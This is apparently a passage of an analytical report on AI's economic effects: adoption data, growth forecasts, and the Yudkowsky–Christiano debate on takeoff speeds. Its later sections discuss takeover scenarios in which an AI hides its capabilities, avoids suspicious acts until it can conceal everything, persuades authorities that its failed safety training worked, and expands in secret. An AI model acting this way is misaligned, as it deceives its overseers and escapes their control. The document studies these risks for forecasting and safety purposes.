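David and Wright think that technology alone can't explain the surge. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914 as regional networks replaced small plants, partly because political changes freed the power companies from town governments. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. The higher wages gave firms a strong reason to get more out of each worker. Henry Ford also publicised his assembly-line methods, so competitors could copy them quickly.

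Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing but by only 22% in the whole private economy, or about 2% a year. Even with nearly every industry improving at once, electrification brought nothing close to explosive growth.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow observed that computers had not produced the surge in productivity that people expected. Productivity growth had fallen from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). The surge came from 1995 to 2004, about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Growth in output per hour then slowed to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate during the surge, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026).

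Nine years of 3% annual growth instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. This large gain was closer to a gradual, one-time increase in the level of output per hour than to a lasting rise in its growth rate.

Some of the paradox came from poor data. In September 1996, official figures showed average productivity growth of 0.89% a year for 1989 to 1995. After revisions, the figure for those years is now 1.51%, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The slump looked much deeper to economists in 1996 than it was, so weak early figures for AI could also turn out to be wrong.

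David compared an observer in 1990, two decades after the microprocessor, with one in 1900, two decades after Edison's power stations. If the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 corresponds to Edison's power stations, 2026 corresponds to about 1885.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

In the best-known low estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% and output by at most 0.9% over ten years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast this with a thought experiment by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up innovation, raising economic growth to perhaps 10% a year.

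Acemoglu estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of output that comes from tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cuts costs by 11% in tasks worth 5% of output, the economy saves 55 cents on every $100 it produces, a gain of 0.55%. This method works well for small savings but becomes inaccurate for very large ones, because people then change how much of each thing they buy.

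The result depends entirely on the two numbers. If AI affected 40% of output and cut costs there by 25%, the same rule would give a gain of 10%, or nearly 1% a year for a decade. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but estimates both numbers from newer studies. It includes more occupations and stronger effects on each.

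Other critics object to what he left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online essay, argues that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although research may be the most important channel. It suggests that even a mild change, such as more fields using methods that need a lot of computing power, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu left research out because he thought AI was unlikely to produce large scientific advances within ten years. That is defensible for a forecast of the 2020s and early 2030s, given how long it takes to develop drugs and build factories. But his figure has almost no bearing on superintelligent AI, because he assumed such AI wouldn't affect that period.

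### Automating ordinary work or automating research

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, predicts enormous growth from AI but argues that it will come through ordinary adoption. Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour grew 1.9% a year. Private research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to that growth, and public research probably added as much again, so research accounted for about 20% of the total. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

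Firms also spend about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour throughout the economy raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more research. A company selling capable AI would therefore find its biggest market in ordinary labour. Firms also have less incentive to pay for research because much of the benefit goes to other firms.

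Research jobs may also be among the harder ones to automate. In the essay, Epoch AI lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of them. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. Epoch AI expects that by the time AI could do all 14, it could also do most other jobs, and several waves of automation would already have disrupted the labour market.

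*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* calls this path a "general automation explosion" and suggests it might make growth at least ten times faster than today. In the forum discussion of the essay, one of its authors adds that in the long run AI should match or surpass people at virtually everything. The dispute is therefore about whether growth will come mainly from R&D or from broad automation, not about how capable AI will become. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to the essay, calls its argument "big-if-true" because so many people expect an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

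The historical 20% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects how much research people did as well as how useful research is, and research effort grew gradually over those decades. If AI multiplied all research effort, including equipment, by a thousand, output would eventually be 2.3 times as high under Epoch AI's estimate of the effect of research, and about eight times as high under a larger published estimate that the essay also considers. Doubling ordinary labour would raise output by only 52%. Research could therefore contribute most of the growth if AI could expand it far more than it could expand other work.

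Epoch AI answers that nobody could expand research that much without equipment and experiments, which come from the rest of the economy. This seems right for medicine and materials, but less convincing for software, where most of the work happens on computers the laboratory already owns.

### Why use can lag far behind capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for reasons that have little to do with how good AI gets. In the guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages: researchers develop new methods, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better AI speeds up the first stage, but most of the delay is in the others. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan said the effects would unfold over decades.

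They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a new model when it makes the model available, which can take a day. Diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, less than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. (Both figures are now old, and AI has improved a great deal since.)

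Legal limits are the clearest example of a delay that a better model can't remove. An AI might diagnose patients more accurately than a doctor, but the doctor is still liable for malpractice, has to follow a professional code and can use only software that meets medical device rules. A hospital can't hand over the decision until legislators, regulators or courts change those rules. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows how much this costs.

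Even where the law allows AI, competition can cancel the benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write three times as many documents, each side pays for more reading and neither is more likely to win. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of legal work and some of scientific research works this way.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between what AI can do and how AI laboratories use it. Even if an AI could do all of a laboratory's research as well and as cheaply as people do, the laboratory might still employ people because adoption is slow or the law requires it. They add that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even if AI capabilities began to accelerate on their own.

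These limits affect some industries much more than others. Nobody needs a licence to write software or advertisements, so those industries could change within a few years, while medicine and aviation changed later. Whether this is enough for a boom depends on how large the lightly regulated industries are and how much the others hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though they doubt that self-improvement could overcome limits outside the technology.

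### How many firms use AI, and for what

The most detailed record of business adoption comes from the United States, where the Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

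Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Under the new wording, the share rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 21% two quarters later, an increase of about one-sixth. Adoption may have slowed, but the change of question makes that hard to confirm.

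Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many were. If the latest predictions are equally accurate, AI use will grow steadily in the near future, with no sudden jump.

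*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports how deeply firms use AI, based on a special set of questions asked from November 2025 to January 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in some business function | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Very large firms in information, finance and professional services that use AI | 50% to 60% |
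| AI-using firms that use it in three or fewer functions | 57% |
| AI-using firms that use it only to help workers with tasks | 66% |
| Firms with a fall in employment because of AI | 2% |

The most common use was in sales and marketing. Firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better, but this doesn't prove that AI helped them, since successful firms can more easily afford to experiment.

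Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI, at work or privately, in May 2026. Allen puts use at work at about 41% in November 2025. But many of these people use it only occasionally. Narayanan notes that when about 40% of American adults used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

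That last measure is the fairest comparison with electricity, because the historical figures show the share of factory power that was electric, not the number of factories that owned a motor. By that measure, AI had got about as far in two years as factory electrification had in the two decades to 1900.

### Productivity and the data-centre boom

Output per hour in American business rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and statisticians revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives growth over the whole year, which is a better guide.

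Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of the improvement, because nearly half of the later period came before ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was also no higher than the 2.2% average. Even if AI had caused the entire improvement, it would have added only 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, while going from 3% growth to explosive growth of 30% would take 27.

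Spending on data centres can raise growth before anyone benefits from AI, and even if the finished data centres turn out to be useless. In a $30 trillion economy, for example, doubling this spending from $300 billion to $600 billion in a year would be an increase worth 1% of output. If $200 billion of the increase paid for imported chips, the remaining $100 billion would add about 0.3 percentage points to the country's growth that year. If spending then stayed at $600 billion, it would add nothing to growth the following year.

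The productivity statistics offer a partial way to tell the two apart. Extra equipment raises labour productivity, or output per hour, but doesn't by itself raise total factor productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the two measures were pointing in opposite directions. Labour productivity was growing, so the weak one was presumably total factor productivity. Heavy investment without much benefit from AI would produce this pattern, but so could the early stage of a real boom, while firms were still learning to use what they had bought.

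*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives a different reason for caution, which is that the recent figures look more like those of 2009 than those of the late 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, productivity rose because output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. After the financial crisis of 2009, measured productivity rose because employers cut working hours faster than output fell, not because of a technological boom. The third quarter of 2026 doesn't quite fit the 2009 pattern, since output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours barely changed, but it is only one quarter.

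Official figures may also miss some of the growth. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that statistics leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate the country's growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. These estimates cover only the sale of chips, not what people achieve with them.

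Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains from AI in narrow tasks, but "early and mixed" evidence for whole economies. Federal Reserve researchers quoted in Fortune point out that people usually recognise a long period of high growth only in hindsight. Revisions to the 1989–95 figures, of about 0.6 percentage points, were nearly as large as the whole improvement since 2019. A modest boom could therefore already be under way unnoticed, but an economy growing ten times as fast as usual would be very hard to miss.

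### Growth forecasts and what they assume

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth are answers to different questions, because each assumes a different kind of AI.

| Forecast | Effect on output | Extra growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.9% higher after 10 years | 0.1 points | AI cheapens some existing tasks and doesn't change research |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% higher after 20 years, 19% after 40 | 0.2 points, later 0.7 | automation continues much as before, and slow tasks hold back the rest |
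| Goldman Sachs | 7% higher after 10 years | 0.7 points | firms adopt AI widely |
| Epoch AI | growth perhaps ten times today's rate or more | 20 points or more | AI eventually does most of the work throughout the economy |

The International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.4% world growth in 2027 belongs with the first three. Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of growth from 2% to 4% "transformational", because countries have struggled to achieve even small lasting improvements. They assume that human judgement will remain necessary in science for about the next ten years.

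Only the forecast in the last row assumes anything like machines that can replace workers in general. The low forecasts don't contradict it, because they rest on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and by when. Someone could consistently accept Acemoglu's number for the AI of 2024 and Epoch AI's for a much later system. Jones's own work spans the range, from the thought experiment with 10% growth to the cautious simulation with Tonetti, partly because the simulation gives more weight to tasks that improve slowly.

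### How fast adoption could become

We can't be sure from past lags how long this one will last. The next table shows the average extra growth during adoption for two of the eventual gains discussed earlier. The 50% gain comes from making computer work free when σ is one half, and the tenfold gain comes from making 90% of all tasks free.

| Time until adoption is complete | Eventual gain of 50% | Eventual gain of tenfold |
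|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1% a year | 6% a year |
| 20 years | 2% a year | 12% a year |
| 10 years | 4% a year | 26% a year |
| 5 years | 8% a year | 58% a year |
| 2 years | 22% a year | 216% a year |

If firms took as long to adopt AI as they took to electrify, even a tenfold gain would produce growth no faster than ordinary catch-up growth. To pass Davidson's threshold, a tenfold gain would have to be completed in less than about nine years, and the 50% gain within about a year and a half.

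There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than motors did. Software needs no new building, and customers can start using a better model the day it appears. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity or computing ever fell. It also estimates that the memory chips manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. The upper figure is about the size of the American workforce.

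Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that AI is already spreading faster than most technologies in history, citing ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is enough time for curious people to try something but not for anyone to change how they work. They add that a year later the number of users had apparently only doubled. They accept that instant deployment has removed the time people once had to get used to a new technology while its price fell. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

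AI might also do much of the work needed to adopt it. An agent that can use the same screens and programs as a clerk could start work without a new computer system. It could also write software to connect old databases, train staff and redesign the process. Electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. If this works, each improvement in AI would shorten the delay before firms could use it.

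But when factories electrified, putting one electric motor in the steam engine's place was also easy, and it brought little benefit. Similarly, an agent that replaces a clerk at one desk could leave the six-day wait for approval unchanged. Suppose a full reorganisation takes four years: two for software and planning, one for persuading and retraining people, and one for legal approval. If AI cut the software and planning to a month, the reorganisation would still take just over two years. Adoption would be nearly twice as fast, which would be a historic change, but further improvements in AI could save at most another month unless they also sped up persuasion, retraining or legal approval.

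New firms could avoid part of this delay because they have no old process to abandon and no staff to retrain, much like the companies that built all-electric factories in the 1920s. A new insurer that started with AI agents could take customers from established companies as fast as it could win those customers' trust and satisfy its regulator. This could happen in a year or two where customers switch easily and entry needs little capital, as in software or translation. It would probably take much longer in hospitals, railways and construction.

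So adoption by many separate users could be fast enough for explosive growth, but only if AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. If AI can do only computer work, fast adoption could produce a few years of growth at catch-up rates. The surveys so far show neither explosive growth nor growth at catch-up rates.

### One supplier with millions of customers

If all the adopters rent their AI from one company, ownership is concentrated but the growth is still diffuse. A single supplier would probably make that growth more sudden, because every customer would get each better model on the same day and start to reorganise at about the same time. They would still finish at different times, because an advertising agency can change its methods faster than a hospital.

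The harm from losing the supplier depends on how far behind its rivals are. If a rival's costs fall at the same rate, 13-fold a year, but run six months behind, customers who switched would pay about 3.6 times as much for the same performance. The least profitable uses would stop, but most of the boom would probably survive.

The supplier's lead also affects who gets the money. Suppose an insurer saves $10 million a year with AI. It might pay $1 million for the service if several suppliers compete, or $9 million if there is only one. The insurer adopts AI in both cases, and its contribution to national output is about the same, so growth figures alone would not show who gained, though income statistics might. Labour's share of American business output fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. But many things besides AI affect that share, and it doesn't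 show which companies received the rest.

Suppliers have started to help their customers reorganise. OpenAI sends its own engineers to companies such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they also work with farmers on recommendations for using pesticides. This could speed up adoption considerably. The supplier also learns how its customers' businesses work, and if it learned enough, it might stop renting out its AI and compete with them directly, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool does.

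A single supplier would also give governments a single place to intervene. One order to the supplier could change what a million users are able to do by the next day, without the inspectors in every industry that regulating those users directly would take. A serious fault in the model could affect them all just as quickly. An economy that depended on one supplier could therefore lose much of its new growth far more suddenly than it gained it.

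## Whether growth would show before, during or after one AI's rise to dominance

If growth always sped up before an AI could dominate the world, people could see the change in economic statistics and have time to respond. But if an AI could gain control while the economy was still growing 3% a year, anyone who waited for a boom before acting would be too late.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how preparation would differ between gradual and sudden growth. If growth rises gradually, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening while AI is still fairly weak. Laboratories can test those weaker systems and governments have time to get involved, though the outcome depends on competition between many actors and nobody is really in charge. If the change is sudden, most people still think it is decades away when it happens, and whoever builds the AI must have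 every safeguard ready beforehand. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect ...*, an online post, adds that in the sudden case the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about it would have to do most of the safety research.

### Christiano's doubling test

"Takeoff" usually means AI's passage from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a forecast published in February 2018, Christiano predicted that the economy would complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling began. The same criterion is used to classify a takeoff as slow if this happens and fast if it doesn't. He likewise expects an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one. In effect, a takeoff is slow if the economy spends a few years growing at about 19% a year on its way to 100%.

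AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to history. It found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. In one, world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The figures come mostly from DeLong's series, which is very rough for such early dates, so better data could easily remove both exceptions.

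*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, objects that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test, because a fast-growing sector hardly affects total output until it is large. A reply, evidently by Christiano, considers a case where AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI alone nearly doubles world output, and ordinary growth supplies the rest of the doubling.

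The next table extends this calculation to other growth rates, assuming that human output grows 3% a year.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3-fold | fast |

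The dividing line is about 3.2-fold a year. The second and third cases get opposite labels under the test, but people living through them would probably notice little difference.

In the same reply, Christiano raises his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but nearly all the cases he has in mind are borderline. He thinks AI output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote. He expects this growth to slow because new computers take time to build and investment can't keep rising at the same pace. He also expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, which would make AI's effect visible earlier. But AI systems might do far more AI research than people do, so progress could speed up once they did the work of millions of people, long before they matched the work of billions.

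In April 2025, the forecast for a slow takeoff stood at 57% on *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

### An ordinary economy until the end

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the test in a written commentary and an online chat. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until an AI takes control, and most of his reasons concern limits on what people will let AI do. He says governments could already raise output a great deal by allowing more immigration and housing, and that if they forbid people to build houses, they will forbid AIs too. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time if approval still took as long as it does now.

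He also expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, far more advanced than anything for sale. The economy would still be adopting much older AI when the prototype appeared.

An AI might also hide what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year. Growth during that year would be lower than the AI's real abilities would allow. Yudkowsky points out that an AI able to hide 95% of what its actions mean would still get caught if it did anything suspicious, so it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. Steady improvement in its ability to hide could therefore change its behaviour very suddenly.

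These are good reasons to expect growth to lag behind AI's abilities, but they don't show that growth would hardly change. Software and advertising need few permits, and a scheming AI in one laboratory would not stop other companies from selling weaker systems that weren't scheming. Yudkowsky allows for an early boom. In one of his examples, fairly crude AI persuades voters to open their borders and permit more building, and world output doubles in four years. That would count as a slow takeoff, but he thinks a later AI would still kill everyone.

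### Why GDP could miss a shift in power

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, values goods and services mainly at their market prices. Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author of the AI Impacts page, argues that GDP is a poor guide to when AI will become dangerous or how quickly. He reasons that people trying to prevent a disaster most need to know when they will lose most of their ability to influence what happens. He calls this the "point of no return" and thinks it could come years before an AI openly takes control.

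Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. But the two might require different abilities, and each would follow those abilities after its own delay. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He argues that the point of no return could easily come first, though he doesn't claim it must.

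One AI could become dominant before growth rises, partly because GDP lags behind capability. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace shop assistants, but a political faction might think it worth the money as a secret adviser. Speeding up the whole economy takes time because it requires cheap AI, new products and new factories. Conquest can be quick, and Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. An AI might not need to conquer anything if its only serious opponents were a small group of researchers who said its safety training had failed. It would only have to help persuade the authorities that the training had worked.

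GDP also leaves out much of what people produce but don't sell. In a cold war between superpowers, each side might keep its best AI for its own use. Statisticians usually value government work at what it costs, so a military laboratory that spent $10 billion would add about $10 billion to GDP whether it achieved nothing or designed a weapon that no other country could resist.

Finally, control of an economy can change without any change in its output. GDP measures what an economy produces, regardless of who controls it. If an AI took over every factory in the world tomorrow and ran them exactly as before, it would become dominant without affecting growth.

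Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up strongly only in the nineteenth century. A critic replied that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. The example also involves several rival empires over hundreds of years, so it is a weak precedent for one agent taking control quickly.

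His more convincing examples show how the doubling test could mislead. In one, firms need years to put new AI to use. Weaker systems are already very profitable, small disasters have alarmed the public, and many projects compete. But better AI arrives before the older systems have spread through the economy, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff counts as fast under the test, although people had years of warning.

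In the other example, a government pools its country's computers and builds an AI that matches human intelligence but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon defeats everyone who might have restrained it. It is too expensive to transform the economy immediately, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff counts as slow under the test, although the point of no return came before the boom.

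Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that could make it safer: whether small failures come before large ones, whether people are alarmed, whether there are many projects and many kinds of AI, and whether the world is visibly changing. These conditions are much harder to measure than GDP. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, also finds the concepts of "fast" and "slow" takeoff unclear, and wishes that debates about AI safety relied on them less.

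Forecasters expect some delay between capability and growth. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow ...* (2020) gave a 58% chance that world GDP would rise by 30% or more in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. The remaining 42% could reflect restrictions, bottlenecks or a disaster. On a related question, the median forecast was that world output would first exceed its previous annual high by 25% about 3.4 years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The range for that forecast was from 1.6 years before AGI to almost 14 years after it.

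### Whether a weaker AI would earn a fortune first

Christiano replies mainly by applying his argument about slightly worse systems to an AI that could take over the world. If somebody can raise a certain sum to build that AI, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to build a weaker one and earn six months of "absurd profits". He expects these profits to attract enormous investment. He thinks AI companies will probably have revenues in the trillions of dollars by the time AI is close to transforming the world.

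Yudkowsky answers that the weaker AI might be a superhuman translator, which could make its owner very rich for six months without coming close to doubling world output. If it added $500 billion to a $100 trillion world economy, growth that year would rise by half a percentage point, well within normal yearly variation. Huge profits could therefore come first and still be hard to see in GDP. AI companies' revenue would be a better warning sign, and Kokotajlo agrees that even their share prices are a significantly better guide than world GDP.

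Revenue might also help settle which view is right. Suppose that on the sudden view, AI revenue before takeoff is equally likely to peak in any of the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. Revenue of $100 billion would then rule out four of the six, and someone who started with even odds between the two views should now give the gradual one 75%. Supporters of the sudden view object that it doesn't commit them to any forecast of what ordinary AI will earn. This seems partly fair, because translation alone was always an obvious market for AI. But the objection would be hard to defend once ordinary AI was earning tens of trillions of dollars and had already transformed the economy.

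A project may also choose not to sell its best AI. If a laboratory can rent out an hour of computing for $10 or use it for research that it values at $30, it will prefer the research. As its AI gets better at research, the laboratory has more reason to keep its computers for itself, so its sales might even fall while its capabilities grow rapidly. Its managers might also worry that an impressive product would attract rivals, thieves or the government.

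A laboratory that kept its best system from customers would still need money for computers, whether from a government, a profitable older product or very patient investors. Its rivals would keep selling systems nearly as good, unless they held back too, and those sales would add to growth. A leader could plausibly hide its best system for months, but preventing any sign of a boom for several years would be much harder, unless the leader was so far ahead that nobody else had much to sell.

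### Counting output that nobody buys

Even a perfectly informed statistician would have trouble measuring an economy in which one agent produced mostly for itself. Suppose an AI starts the year with ten factories, each of which would cost a human firm $1 billion to build. The factories build more factories, doubling their number every month, and the AI buys and sells nothing. This is much faster than the earlier estimates of about a year for the first doubling of robot factories. By the end of the year the AI has 40,960 factories, while the rest of the world's output has risen from $100 trillion to $103 trillion.

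| How statisticians value the new factories | Value of the AI's output | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| They count only what the AI sells | nothing | 3% |
| At what each one costs the AI, say $1 million | $41 billion | 3.04% |
| At the old price of $1 billion each | $41 trillion | 44% |

So the same year could be recorded as ordinary or as the greatest boom in history. Statisticians already face a small version of this problem when a company builds its own warehouse. They count the warehouse as investment and value it at the price of similar buildings or, if there are none, at what it cost to build. Neither rule works well for the AI. It pays no wages, so its costs are a poor measure of what it has made. The old price is no better, because a buyer who would pay $1 billion for the eleventh factory would hardly pay as much for the forty-thousandth. After a second year there would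 be 168 million factories, worth a meaningless $168,000 trillion at the old price.

Instead of using prices, the statisticians could count physical output, such as electricity, steel and machines. This would better indicate the AI's power, since an agent with 40,960 factories could produce many weapons. Or they could count what people consume, which would better indicate human living standards. In the example, consumption rises as it would have without the AI. If the AI also took enough land and electricity to cut everyone else's output by 10%, GDP based on sales would show a severe recession even though industry was expanding faster than ever before.

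Whether a takeoff counts as slow can depend on what counts as output. Yudkowsky says that if an AI converting the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling of output, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. If only goods for people count, no one-year doubling would ever happen in his scenario. Christiano makes a similar point about AI research, whose benefits come later, in his reply to the forum post. He imagines alien accountants who value everything on Earth by what it will eventually be worth. They would probably see output rise earlier than human statisticians would, and he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely by their measure.

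### What a dominant agent would want

Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, machines and computers, so a dominant agent would have a reason to expand. That reason would be most urgent before its position was secure, when a rival might still overtake it or a government shut it down. But rapid building would attract attention, so an AI that relied on secrecy might stay small until it could defend itself, and then expand as fast as its machines allowed.

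Once the AI was secure, it could wait. A firm in a competitive market loses customers if it delays, but an AI without rivals would lose only time. If it expected to use the sun's energy for a billion years, an extra century of careful planning would take up about a ten-millionth of that time. An AI that was impatient, or that wanted something done this year, would still hurry.

People who controlled a dominant AI might also choose to limit growth. They might want to protect the natural world, avoid making their system more powerful before they understood it, or preserve a social order that suited them. A government with this much power could hold growth at 3% indefinitely. Competition would normally prevent that, because a country that held back its growth would fall behind its rivals, but a dominant government would have no serious rivals.

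An agent could also expand enormously without making anything that people want. The standard example is an AI that turns the world into paperclips, which stand for any goal that has no value to humans. Physical output would rise very quickly, but GDP might include only some of the early paperclips, if people bought them.

Even a generous agent might have little effect on GDP. If it cured most diseases and gave the cures away, people would be far better off, but free treatment would add little to measured output, and spending on the old treatments would fall. Measured growth would be higher if the agent charged for the cures, although fewer people might receive them.

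### What a boom, or the lack of one, would reveal

How much anyone can learn from growth figures depends on how often dominance and growth occur together, which nobody knows. Suppose one AI becomes dominant in ten of 100 possible futures, and a boom comes first in five of those ten. Suppose a boom also comes in 18 of the other 90, driven by many firms using AI.

If the boom arrives, 23 futures remain possible and five of them lead to a dominant AI. The risk rises from 10% to 22%, but in most of these futures no AI becomes dominant. If no boom comes before the critical moment, 77 futures remain and five of them lead to dominance, so the risk falls only to 6.5%. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that growth would almost never come first would learn even less from the absence of a boom, while someone who agreed with Christiano would find it much more reassuring, because Christiano expects very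 powerful AI to have clear effects on the economy before any AI can take over.

Growth of 20% a year would be strong evidence that AI had become extremely productive. To find out whether one agent was responsible, people would have to look at who controlled the computers and factories, and whether anyone could still switch to another supplier. If growth were low, they would instead need to find out what the leading laboratories were doing with their unreleased systems.
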